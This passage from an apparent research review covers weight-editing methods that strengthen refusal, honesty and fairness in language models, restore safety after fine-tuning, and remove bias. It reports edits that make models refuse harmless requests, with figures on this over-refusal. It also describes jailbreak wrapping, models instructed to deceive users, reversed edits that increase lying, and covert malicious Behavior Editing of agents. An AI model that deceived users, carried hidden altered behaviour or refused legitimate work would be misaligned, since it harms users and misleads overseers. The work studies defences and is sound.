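ROSI was much less effective at repairing accidental damage. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions with a low-rank adapter reduced its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, while applying it beforehand kept the rate at 98.6% after the same fine-tuning. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that a rank-one change struggles to restore safety representations once fine-tuning has disrupted them. The Dolphin results don't fit this explanation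 well, since those models recovered even after fine-tuning aimed directly at removing safety behavior, though a system prompt may have contributed to their recovery. An owner who plans to fine-tune a model would do better to apply ROSI first, although this advice rests on one model and one set of training data.

### Early attempts to weaken harmful output

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted fact-editing methods such as ROME in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. These methods usually look for the subject of a sentence, but a harmful request wrapped in several sentences of jailbreak text has no such subject. The paper's method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), therefore compares whole responses.

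DINM starts from one harmful request x with a safe response and an unsafe one. It feeds both responses through the model and picks the layer at which their activations are furthest apart. It then adjusts one MLP matrix in that layer with a few steps of training, which minimise

−c log P′(y_safe | x) + D_KL(P′‖P).

The left-hand term rewards the edited model P′ for giving the safe response. The right-hand term penalises departures from the original model P on a harmless request, and c balances the two. DINM also appends a sentence to every user request, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable. The edit takes less than ten seconds on one graphics processor.

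Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured safety on four kinds of request that differed from the one used for the edit. Some dropped the jailbreak text, and others changed the jailbreak text, the harmful question or both. On average, the share of safe responses rose from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral 7B. Part of this improvement came from the added sentence. In a test on Mistral that also included the original request, 71.6% of responses were safe with the sentence alone, 80.3% with the weight edit alone and 96.6% with both. When the sentence was combined with an edit to a randomly chosen layer, 67.9% were safe, which was lower than with the sentence alone.

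The edit also made Mistral refuse harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models typically apologised and said that they had no opinions or biases. This is probably partly because the safe response in each training example was an apology followed by a refusal. Mistral's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 42.9%. Conventional safety training lowered it much further, to 10.3% with fine-tuning on safe responses and 6.1% with a form of preference alignment. DINM did fairly little damage by comparison, but a drop of eight percentage points is still noticeable.

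There is little evidence that DINM weakens a harmful part of the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to score the toxicity of the edited weights and found that their toxicity had fallen by 2.72%. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to explain such a large change in behaviour, and they describe their account of the mechanism as hypothetical.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, aimed to change behaviour without training the language model at all. They first train a small linear classifier, or probe, to tell toxic text from non-toxic text using the model's activations. It was right about 90% of the time, which suggests that toxicity varies along a direction p. The edit then targets matrices in the MLPs whose rows act as switches. Each row v multiplies the incoming vector x, and the result v·x determines how strongly one unit contributes to the output.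 The method picks the rows that point most nearly opposite to p, whose units tend to stay off while the model writes toxic text, and changes each to

v′ = v + αp.

Suppose that v·x = −1 and p·x = 3 while the model is writing something toxic. With α = 0.5, the result becomes −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and the unit switches on. The method leaves the units that contribute to toxic text in place and switches on others to counteract them. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that this worked better than switching off the contributors. But the rule selects units by what keeps them off, regardless of what they write when they are on, so only experiments can show whether they help.

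The edit changed 16,384 of 352,256 rows in Llama 2 7B. The changed rows hold about 1% of the model's weights. Toxicity on a standard set of prompts fell from 51.4% to 5.2%. A separate edit to the chat version raised the share of jailbreak attempts it resisted from 64.6% to 77.4%. Wang, Yue and colleagues report that the edits preserved general abilities, but Zhao and colleagues later found that models edited this way often produced garbled or irrelevant output.

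### Rescaling weights by contrast

The edit that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues published in October 2026 is more selective about what it weakens, because it compares each weight's importance under orders to misbehave and under orders to behave. For honesty, the researchers asked the same 25 general-knowledge questions with instructions to answer falsely (set F) and truthfully (set T). Each matrix multiplies a vector of inputs, and they measured how active each input was on average under both kinds of instruction. Calling these averages n_F and n_T, the contrast for input j is

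c_j = v·n_F − (1 − v)·n_T, where v = r/(1 + r),

and the score of a weight W_ij that multiplies this input is

s_ij = |W_ij|·c_j.

The contrast is positive only if n_F is more than 1/r times n_T. For honesty, r was 0.37, so an input had to be at least 2.7 times as active when the model was told to lie as when it told the truth. An input with n_F = 6 and n_T = 2 has a contrast of about 0.16, while one with n_F = 20 and n_T = 10 has a contrast of −1.9. The second input ranks lower, despite being more active, because it is also highly active when the model tells the truth.

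The method then rescales the highest-scoring 4% of weights in every attention and MLP matrix. The effective edit is smaller, because only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had a positive score and the rest of the 4% were mostly weights close to zero. Editing only the positive-scoring weights gave the same average honesty as the full edit, while editing only the others left the models almost as dishonest as before.

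#### Honesty

LIARS' BENCH contains 537 test items in which a system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues first asked each model the question plainly, then counted any later answer that contradicted the first as a lie. The average rate of honest answers across five models rose from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 78.7% for activation steering and 77.4% for a system prompt requiring honesty.

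The comparison with the honesty prompt is less certain than these averages suggest. The averages appear to include the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, although the results for single models list the 7-billion version. With the larger model, the averages would be 62.6% and 87.2%. For the 7-billion version, the edit is 3.4 points ahead of the honesty prompt in the main results but 17 points behind it in an appendix. The edit still clearly produces a large gain over the unedited models. In Llama 3.1 8B, honest answers rose from 31.0% to 87.7%.

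Larger models gained more from the edit, but they also gained from the honesty prompt. On LIARS' BENCH, the prompt made Qwen2.5 32B honest 99.0% of the time with no rise in perplexity, which was slightly better than the edit. Editing is therefore most useful when the model's owner can't control the prompt, for instance when customers write their own. The edit also raised honesty by 7.2 points more than the chosen alternatives when the order to lie was hidden in a retrieved document.

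The edit's effect was less predictable in longer conversations. In one experiment, the user asked again after the model had given a false answer. The edit raised the share of honest answers from 21.4% to 90.3% in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 58.4% to 51.3% in Falcon3 3B.

#### Sexism

The researchers built a separate edit for sexism from 25 questions about gender, paired with instructions to give sexist or fair answers. They tested it on 116 new questions, using new system prompts with instructions to give sexist answers. The table gives the percentage of sexist answers, including results for a system prompt with instructions to be fair.

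| Model | Unedited | Fairness prompt | Edit | Edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3 3B | 50.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 14.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.4 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.2 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| Average | 57.9 | 30.2 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

The edit's average lead over the prompt was statistically significant, but OLMo was the only individual model with a significant lead. Combining the edit and the prompt helped more because they tended to fail on different questions. In Llama, the edit alone left 38 sexist answers and the prompt alone left 44, but only 19 questions got sexist answers in both cases.

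The effect was smaller with human raters than with the automatic judge. In a preliminary study, the raters found sexist content in 53% of the unedited models' answers and 38% of the edited models' answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also rated the edited models' answers as the fairest and most useful, so the edit does not seem to have reduced sexism just by making the answers worse.

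These tests check whether a model obeys an order to be sexist. They don't show whether the edit also reduces the stereotyped preferences the model has without such an order, which metrics such as the stereotype score are meant to capture.

#### Capability checks

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues accepted a setting only if it passed several checks on validation data. The honesty edit had to limit the rise in perplexity and keep answers honest when the system prompt told the model to be honest. Its advantage also could not come merely from making the model say "true" or "false" more often. The sexism edit could not reduce helpful answers to ordinary questions about gender, or compliance with harmless style instructions, by more than five points.

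The checks did not detect every loss in performance. They did not include MMLU, on which Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.4 points after the honesty edit. When the researchers added a requirement that MMLU fall by no more than five points, the edit still beat the alternatives on average. It also lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format. The average drop was 6.2 points, larger than for any of the alternatives, and Phi-4-mini lost 12.0 points.

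The loss of obedience may be partly inherent in the method. When the researchers tested Llama's sexism edit on LIARS' BENCH, honest answers rose from 37.9% to 74.7%, although they had used no instructions to lie in making the edit. They conclude that the edit removes some shared mechanism for following orders to produce content the model would otherwise avoid. The edit hardly changed how often the model lied when the situation encouraged lying but nobody had told it to lie.

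### The cost of refusing more

Over-refusal is the typical side effect of strengthening alignment, because a model can represent harmful and harmless requests similarly. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses any request that scores at least 5 along its refusal direction. A disguised request for help with fraud scores 4.8, and a question about how to kill a computer process scores 4.7. An edit that adds 0.4 to every score makes the model refuse both. In an extreme case, Joad and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests to nearly 100%.

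Whether the edit is worthwhile depends heavily on what share of requests are harmful. ROSI raised Qwen2.5 0.5B's refusal of harmful requests by 8.9 percentage points and lowered its compliance with benign ones by 7.2. Abu Shairah and colleagues note that their smallest models gained more in refusal than they lost in compliance. But if 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the edited model refuses about nine more of those and about 713 more harmless ones. That may still be worthwhile if the nine are dangerous enough, though probably not for a small model that few people would use for anything dangerous.

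The published figures may also understate the problem, because the ROSI tests used ordinary benign instructions, not borderline ones like those in XSTest.

The same side effect can take the form of unwanted corrections, as it did when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested legitimate requests for fiction. After the honesty edit, Llama's compliance with role-play requests fell from 98% to 54%. The sexism edit reduced Qwen2.5 3B's compliance with harmless style instructions, such as speaking like a pirate, from 87.5% to 66.7%, though the test had only 24 of these instructions, so each one accounts for about four percentage points.

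### Edits that reduce over-refusal

An owner can also edit a model to reduce mistaken refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite one such method, from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2025), which removes a single vector. The difficulty is to do this without also losing justified refusals.

A two-dimensional example shows how an edit could separate justified refusal from mistaken refusal. Suppose justified refusal lies along (1, 0) and mistaken refusal along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) would leave the justified signal with only 64% of its squared length. If the editor first subtracts the part of the mistaken direction that lies along the justified one, the remainder is (0, 0.8). Projecting out that remainder leaves the justified signal untouched and reduces the mistaken signal to (0.6, 0), which has 36% of its original squared length. Some mistaken refusals would therefore probably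 remain, and the more the two directions overlap, the less such an edit could reduce them. The edited model would also need testing on harmful requests.

For edits that weaken weights, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest using a more varied set of reference prompts. If the truthful prompts also included legitimate fiction, weights that help a model write stories would show less contrast, so the edit would be less likely to weaken them. They have not yet shown how much this would help.

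### The same tools can make conduct worse

In principle, most of these methods would also work in reverse. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues strengthened the weights that their honesty edit normally weakens. Llama 3.1 8B then lied about 12 points more often, but its perplexity rose by 20% and its accuracy on neutral questions fell by 7 points. Asking the model to lie was more effective, so they do not consider the reversed edit a useful way to make a model deceptive.

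*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) gives more reason for concern, because it uses model editing to steer agents towards either benevolent or malicious conduct. This method, called Behavior Editing, can target what an agent does in a particular situation or the moral judgement behind it. It worked reliably across varied scenarios in the paper's experiments.

Behavior Editing can also shift an agent's moral alignment well beyond a single scenario. This would help if correcting one bad decision also improved others, but it means that an edit that looks local may affect other behavior. For example, a company that edited its purchasing agent to stop accepting bribes would also need to check how the agent treats customers and colleagues. The risk is greater when the editor is malicious, because a buyer who tested the agent only on its usual tasks might never see the situations in which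 its behavior had changed.

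## Restoring or importing safety from another model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when no training example is harmful. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with low-rank adapters on five harmless data sets covering Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, programming and mathematics. On average, the share of harmful questions that the models answered unsafely rose from 2.2% to 33.6%. Other specialised models start from a base model that never learned to refuse, so they have little refusal behaviour to strengthen.

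Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that developers rarely publish the data they use for safety training. But they often publish the aligned model, and its weights contain the result of that training. An editor can transfer part of this result to a model that lacks it, without the data.

### Adding a safety vector

The simplest transfer uses a task vector. If θ stands for the weights of the model that needs repair, the edit is

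θ′ = θ + λ(θ_aligned − θ_unaligned),

where the difference in brackets is the safety vector and λ is its strength. All three models need the same architecture. In practice they also need a common ancestor, because weights in the same position in two separately trained models may do unrelated jobs.

Suppose a model has only two weights, one for refusal and one for mathematics. The aligned model is (2, 1) and its unaligned counterpart is (1, 1.2), so the safety vector is (1, −0.2). Fine-tuning the aligned model on mathematics produces (1.4, 3), which solves problems better but refuses less. The ideal repair would be (2, 3). Adding the safety vector scaled by λ = 0.6 gives (2, 2.88), which restores the refusal weight and slightly lowers the mathematics weight. With λ = 3, the result is (4.4, 2.4). The refusal weight is more than twice its value in the aligned model, and the mathematics weight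 has lost 30% of what fine-tuning added.

Too large a λ can also make a real model less safe, because its layers learned to work with weights in a certain range. When Wu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of a safety vector in a coding model, its programming scores fell. The share of unsafe answers fell at first, then rose.

### The methods of 2024

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their version of this edit RESTA. To get the safety vector, they took the chat model's weights and subtracted those of a copy they had trained to stop refusing. The copy is still helpful, so most of the helpfulness should cancel out. Subtracting the base model would leave both helpfulness and safety in the difference, because developers usually train for the two together. RESTA assumes that ordinary fine-tuning makes a useful change and also subtracts some multiple of the safety vector, which the edit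 adds back.

With λ = 0.5, RESTA reduced unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2% in the models with adapters, and from 22.2% to 4.7% after full fine-tuning. Some of the questions used to build the safety vector came from the same test, but the edit also reduced unsafe answers on a separate set of questions, from 18.2% to 5.9% in the models with adapters. Scores on the fine-tuned tasks fell by an average of 2.4% of their value with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The largest drop, in programming, was two of 164 problems, so these losses are too small to mean much.

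RESTA was less effective in Vietnamese than in English. In models fully fine-tuned on Chinese or English instructions, it reduced the rate of unsafe answers to English questions from 31.4% to 8.2%. For the same questions in Vietnamese, the rate fell only from 45.5% to 24.1%.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, add nothing to the fine-tuned model and instead filter the change that fine-tuning made. For each layer, let V be the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, and let ΔW be the adapter's update. Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ĈΔW, where

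Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The method projects a layer's update to keep only the part that lies along directions in which alignment changed that layer. This is based on the assumption that the rest of the update causes the loss of safety. The method filters only the layers where the original and projected updates differ most.

Taken literally, the formula cannot do this when V is square, because Ĉ is the identity matrix whenever the inverse exists. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C is not a true projection, because how much it scales the update depends on the size of V. If V has singular values of 0.3 and 0.4, C multiplies the matching parts of the update by 0.18 and 0.32, and doubling V doubles both factors. The method therefore shrinks the update in layers that alignment changed only slightly, so some of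 its benefit may come from undoing the fine-tuning.

The faster version worked well in the developers' own tests. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the filtered model's answers averaged 1.06 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, and the model scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Filtering about 11% of the layers was enough in this model, while Llama 3 8B Instruct needed up to 35%.

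Merging the fine-tuned model with the original aligned one requires neither a base model nor an unaligned copy. Farn and colleagues take a weighted average,

θ_merged = (1 − w)θ_aligned + wθ_tuned,

which is the same as θ_tuned + (1 − w)(θ_aligned − θ_tuned). This is the task-vector formula with the fine-tuned model in the role of the unaligned one. It does not assume that the difference isolates safety, because it reverses a share of everything that fine-tuning changed. In the two-weight example, w = 0.5 gives (1.7, 2), which recovers half of the lost refusal and gives up half of the new mathematics.

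Real models did better than this example suggests, because ability need not fall in proportion to the change in the weights. Farn and colleagues tested merging on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, using reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use tasks. Merging often brought the rate of harmful answers close to the aligned model's while maintaining or improving task performance. However, they compared merging only with dropout and weight decay, two general training techniques, and did not test jailbreaks.

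*Safety Arithmetic* (2024) removes a harmful direction from the weights, then steers the model by adding a safety vector to its activations at every layer and token. The vector comes from paired examples of unsafe and safe prompts, and the method assumes that the difference between them points towards safe answers. Because the complete system includes steering, its safety does not show how safe the edited weights would be on their own.

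*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) introduces SafePatching, which derives two patches from the same harmful data, one to strengthen safety and one to limit over-refusal. The method assumes that both patches can be added to a model without cancelling each other. In tests on four aligned models of at most 8 billion parameters, SafePatching achieved a better overall balance than the methods compared with it, and it still worked after repeated patching.

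### EnchTable

EnchTable, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2025, changes both how the safety vector is made and how it is added. Like RESTA, it subtracts a copy of an aligned model that has lost its safety training. But it trains this copy on a linear approximation of the model,

f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ_aligned) + (θ* − θ_aligned)ᵀ∇f(x; θ_aligned),

where f is the model's output for input x, θ* is the copy's weights and ∇f measures how the output responds to small changes in each weight. In a linear model, the effects of two weight changes simply add up, so the safety vector should interfere less with what the fine-tuned model has learned.

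EnchTable then scales the safety vector, by default to a tenth of the length of the fine-tuning change. It also multiplies each layer's part of the vector by e⁻ˢ, where s measures how much the main directions of the safety vector and the fine-tuning change overlap in that layer. The part stays the same size when there is no overlap (s = 0) and shrinks to about 14% of that size when s = 2.

Wu and colleagues tested three specialised models based on Llama 3 8B. Each table cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over four sets of harmful questions, followed by the percentage of task questions answered correctly. The EnchTable column shows the version that edits only the MLPs in the middle layers.

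| Model | Unedited | Safe LoRA | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2 / 67.4 | 4.8 / 53.7 | 2.0 / 61.6 | 1.9 / 64.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 / 59.7 | 57.6 / 3.0 | 4.2 / 44.3 | 0.6 / 59.6 |
| Medicine | 10.9 / 73.7 | 5.4 / 56.9 | 23.5 / 61.7 | 0.2 / 73.8 |

(The unsafe rates for medicine are means of the four test results, because several of the paper's printed averages do not match them.)

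EnchTable made all three models at least as safe as Llama 3 8B Instruct, which gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the questions. It lowered the programming score by three points and barely lowered the mathematics and medicine scores. RESTA was nearly as good for the coding model but more than doubled the medical model's unsafe rate. The other four baselines were general methods for merging models. One, TSVM, made the coding and mathematics models slightly safer than EnchTable did, but it lowered the mathematics score by 15 points, and the medical model still gave unsafe answers to 24% of the questions.

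Safe LoRA's results look better on adapters, the kind of update it was designed for. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on code with an adapter, 27.3% of its answers were unsafe. Safe LoRA reduced this to 2.7% and EnchTable to 5.1%, with only about one point between them in accuracy. RESTA had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the large reduction Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own models with adapters.

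EnchTable also worked on models from other families, though less completely. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it reduced unsafe answers from 32.4% to 5.4%, about the same as RESTA. In a Mistral model, it reduced them from 64.8% to 15.0%, while RESTA left the rate almost unchanged. Several baselines reduced the Qwen model's programming score to zero and made it produce strings of repeated symbols, yet its unsafe rates were between 55% and 76%. The automatic judge may have counted this nonsense as unsafe, so the unsafe rates of broken models may be unreliable.

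The safety seems to come from the aligned model. When Wu and colleagues built the vector from a base model instead, the edited coding model gave unsafe answers to 72.7% of the questions, compared with 2.9% when they used the aligned model. Scaling the vector mattered as much. Without scaling, both safety and programming scores were almost the same as before the edit, which suggests the unscaled vector was too small to have any effect.

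The edited models also resisted many jailbreaks better than Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model from which their safety was imported. Prompts that misrepresented the purpose of a request succeeded over 80% of the time against the unedited coding and mathematics models, about 60% against the Instruct model, and 25% to 45% against the edited models. But none of the tests measured refusals of harmless requests, so the edited models may have done better than the Instruct model simply because they refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

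The whole process took under seven minutes. Conventional preference training of the same coding model took about five hours and left it less safe and less accurate. The conference reviewers noted that searching for good settings could add substantially to the computation required. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

### Importing safety from English

A single model can also be safer in one language than in another. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) found that Llama 3.2 1B gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful questions in English and to 179 of the same questions in Bengali. Their edit uses the model's own behaviour in English as the donor, so it needs no second model.

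The method first identifies "safety neurons", the MLP units whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons made the model safer in several other languages, but by varying amounts. The safety neurons for languages with little training data overlapped less with the English ones, so Liang and colleagues concluded that the edit had to change what activates these neurons as well as strengthen them.

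Let X be the inputs that harmful requests in another language send to a layer, W the weights leading to its safety neurons, and Y the activations of those neurons for the same requests in English. The gap to close is D = Y − XW. The edit chooses a change ΔW that minimises

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

The first term moves harmful requests towards the English pattern, the second discourages changes to harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. ΔW must also have low rank. A formula gives the solution directly, so no training is needed.

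Suppose the edit changes a single weight. A harmful request has an input of 2 and an activation of 1, and the English activation is 3, so raising the weight by 1 would close the gap. It would also shift the activation of a harmless request with an input of 1 by 1. If γ is 1 and λ is negligible, the best change is 0.8, which raises the harmful request's activation to 2.6 and shifts the harmless one's by 0.8.

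Liang and colleagues tested seven models in eight languages, with machine-translated questions and an automatic judge. The table shows the number of unsafe answers out of 313 for five of the models and four of the languages. MGSM tests school mathematics and M-MMLU tests general knowledge, both in several languages.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew | MGSM (%) | M-MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
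| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 | 18.6 → 18.4 | 26.5 → 27.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 | 32.8 → 32.8 | 37.1 → 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60 → 17 | 56 → 14 | 182 → 152 | 118 → 81 | 27.5 → 25.1 | 41.6 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 14 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 | 31.0 → 30.9 | 47.2 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 | 32.0 → 31.6 | 49.4 → 49.2 |

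Of the four languages in the table, Japanese had the largest drop in unsafe answers. The edit was less effective in Bengali, where Llama 3.2 1B still gave unsafe answers to almost half of the questions, and in Hebrew, where both Llama models became slightly less safe. The loss in ability was usually below half a point, but Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 2.4 points in mathematics and Qwen2.5 3B lost 2.3 in general knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B's score on M-MMLU was already close to chance before the edit.

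The main baseline was MPO, a training method that tries to transfer a model's preference for safe answers from English to other languages. On average, the edit reduced unsafe answers more than MPO in the two Llama models but less in all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the fewest unsafe answers on average in every model except Qwen2.5 1.5B, where MPO alone did very slightly better. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, MPO cut unsafe Bengali answers from 98 to 25, and adding the edit cut them to 11. The edit is therefore more useful alongside multilingual training than in place of it.

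The reference texts used in the calculation greatly affect how much mathematical ability the model keeps. Liang and colleagues normally use two kinds. Llama 3.2 1B scored 18.4% in mathematics with both, but 11.0% or 0.1% with only one, depending on which they kept. Results were similar at every rank of the edit from 4 to 512, so the useful part of the change seems to lie along only a few directions.

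### Does the difference isolate safety?

RESTA, Safe LoRA and EnchTable all rely on the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model to represent safety and little else. But the difference between a base model and its chat version also includes the effects of instruction tuning, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-weight example, the −0.2 stands for these effects.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption that the leading directions of the weight difference between a base model and its aligned version represent safety. They fine-tuned five aligned Llama and Qwen models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. If the leading directions represented safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful update than for the mathematical one. But both updates had similar shares of their squared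 length along these directions. Keeping only the part of an update along them made the mathematical update more useful, and the harmful one more harmful, than keeping an equally large part along random directions.

The difference between the alignment directions and random ones was modest. In Llama 3.2 1B, the part of the harmful update along three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5 with the alignment directions and 3.56 with random ones. But the effect went the same way for both kinds of update, so Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that any change along the alignment directions has a large effect.

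They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then tried to filter the harm out of the weight update. Removing the part of the update along the alignment directions lowered harmfulness no faster than removing random parts, and it lowered accuracy in mathematics more. This result is a serious problem for methods that filter updates, including Safe LoRA. It also gives reason to doubt that *LSSF* (2026) does enough to purify a safety vector by keeping only its main components.

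*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about adapters. It reports that training an adapter only to refuse produces an update largely perpendicular to the model's other transformations, whereas full fine-tuning does not. The two results may be compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues also made safety-tuned models, but they started from base models, which would have had to learn to answer questions at the same time. An adapter trained on a capable assistant has less to learn besides refusal.

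It is less clear how much the choice of unaligned model matters in practice. Hsu and colleagues obtained almost the same safety scores whether they subtracted the base model or a harmful version of the chat model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers with those of a safe model, similarly found that Safe LoRA made mostly the same projections in Qwen 2 when V was constructed in two ways. These comparisons show that a mixed difference can still restore refusal, but the rest of the difference could still affect other behaviour.

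Some of the apparent damage may therefore be behaviour copied from the other model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to reply with only working code. Adding a vector from a general assistant could bring back introductions and explanations along with refusal. If the test runs the whole reply as a program, the edited model fails problems that it can still solve. Clearer instructions or a more tolerant test would then recover much of the score, but neither would help if the edit had made the model write repeated symbols.

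Restoring safety from another model can also bring in other useful behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B made it worse at following instructions about format, and Farn and colleagues found that merging it with the original model restored most of that ability along with safety. A similar transfer might explain why EnchTable raised the programming score of Qwen2.5-Coder from 68.3% to 72.6%, since a vector that contained only safety should not make a model better at programming. One could test this by instead adding a vector of the same length from two models that differ in style but are equally safe. If task scores changed by the same amount, the safety part of the original vector would probably not be the cause of the improvement.

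## Removing bias by editing weights

Removing bias is harder to define than removing or restoring refusal, because "bias" covers several kinds of behaviour. An edit can remove one kind and leave the others unchanged.

### Four possible targets

A model with a stereotyped picture of nursing might show it in four ways.

| Target | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the stereotype exists | Says, when asked, that many people picture nurses as women | Direct questions |
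| Preference for stereotyped text | Continues "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than "he" | Probabilities of words or sentences |
| Unequal treatment in decisions | Ranks a woman above an equally qualified man for a nursing job | Matched applications |
| Willingness to write prejudice | Writes a joke mocking male nurses on request | Instructions to write such text |

An edit that makes "he" and "she" equally likely after "The nurse said that" removes the model's preference, at least for that sentence. The model can still explain the stereotype, and it probably should, because a teacher or a content moderator may need that knowledge. It may also still rank a woman's application above a man's, since applications contain names, hobbies and career breaks that weren't part of the edit. And it will probably still write a prejudiced joke when asked, because the request already contains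 the prejudice.

Most methods of bias removal target the model's preference for stereotyped text, which is the easiest of the four targets to measure. The edit that made models less likely to follow instructions to write sexist answers instead targeted their willingness to comply. Success on one target is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

### Group differences that are facts

An edit should also preserve true statements about groups, including those that resemble stereotypes. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that Christians are more likely than followers of other religions to appear in churches. The paper leaves separating such common knowledge from harmful bias to future work.

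Statistics about occupations are harder to deal with. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women. A model that gives "she" a probability of 90% after "The nurse said that" may predict ordinary text well, and equalising the pronouns would then deliberately make its predictions slightly worse. But the statistic doesn't justify preferring one of two equally qualified applicants, and a model that refers to a male nurse as "she" is wrong.

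In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that the genders Llama 3 8B associated with occupations mirrored US labour statistics. They still treat the skew as a structural bias that needs correcting. The ideal edit would leave the model able to give the true figures when asked, but stop them from affecting its decisions about individuals. Whether it should also equalise the pronouns the model uses for each occupation depends on what the model is for.

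### From word vectors to weight matrices

Researchers first used projection to remove bias from word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the direction along which the words in pairs such as "he" and "she" mainly differed. They then projected this direction out of the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", but kept it in the vectors of words that are gendered by definition, such as "hen".

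To test the edit, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and asked ten people to judge each one. Before the edit, all ten called the pair midwife and doctor biased, and nine said the same of registered nurse and physician. After the edit, the highest number calling any pair biased was eight, for hostess and bartender. The edited embedding still produced convent and monastery, which eight people considered appropriate. But salesperson and salesman appeared before and after the edit, and seven people called it biased each time.

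This selective treatment of words is hard to reproduce in a transformer. After the first layer, a word's vector depends on its context, and each weight matrix acts on every word. Someone editing the weights can therefore choose which layers and directions to change, but cannot simply list words to exempt.

Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the layers for their projection method, DAMA, using the same kind of tracing as ROME. They measured how each MLP's output affects the pronoun that follows a profession. In LLaMA 7B, the influence of gender was clearest in the lowest layers at the profession's name and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt. They chose to edit the upper region because it seemed to carry less information about factual gender.

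DAMA then finds the subspace to remove from each layer. It collects the vectors that enter the MLP's output matrix on stereotyped prompts, and optimises output vectors that would make the model produce "he", "she" or "they". Partial least squares, a statistical method, finds the directions in which the matrix's actual outputs best predict the optimised ones. Projecting these directions out of the matrix's output gives the new matrix. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that, if the original matrix was the best least-squares map from inputs to outputs, the new one is the best such map with no output in the removed subspace. The proof covers only that layer's error, so it does not guarantee that the whole model stays fluent or keeps factual information about gender.

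The effect on pronouns is easiest to see with one profession. Annotators gave "lifeguard" a factual gender score of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.6 towards male. From the researchers' regression for the unedited LLaMA 7B, the expected gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" is

0.235 × 0.6 + 0.320 × 0 + 0.072 = 0.213,

or about 21 percentage points in favour of "he". After DAMA it is about one point in favour of "she".

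Other measures improved much less. WinoBias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences with two occupations, such as "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour." The table's accuracy gap is the model's accuracy when the answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the answer does not.

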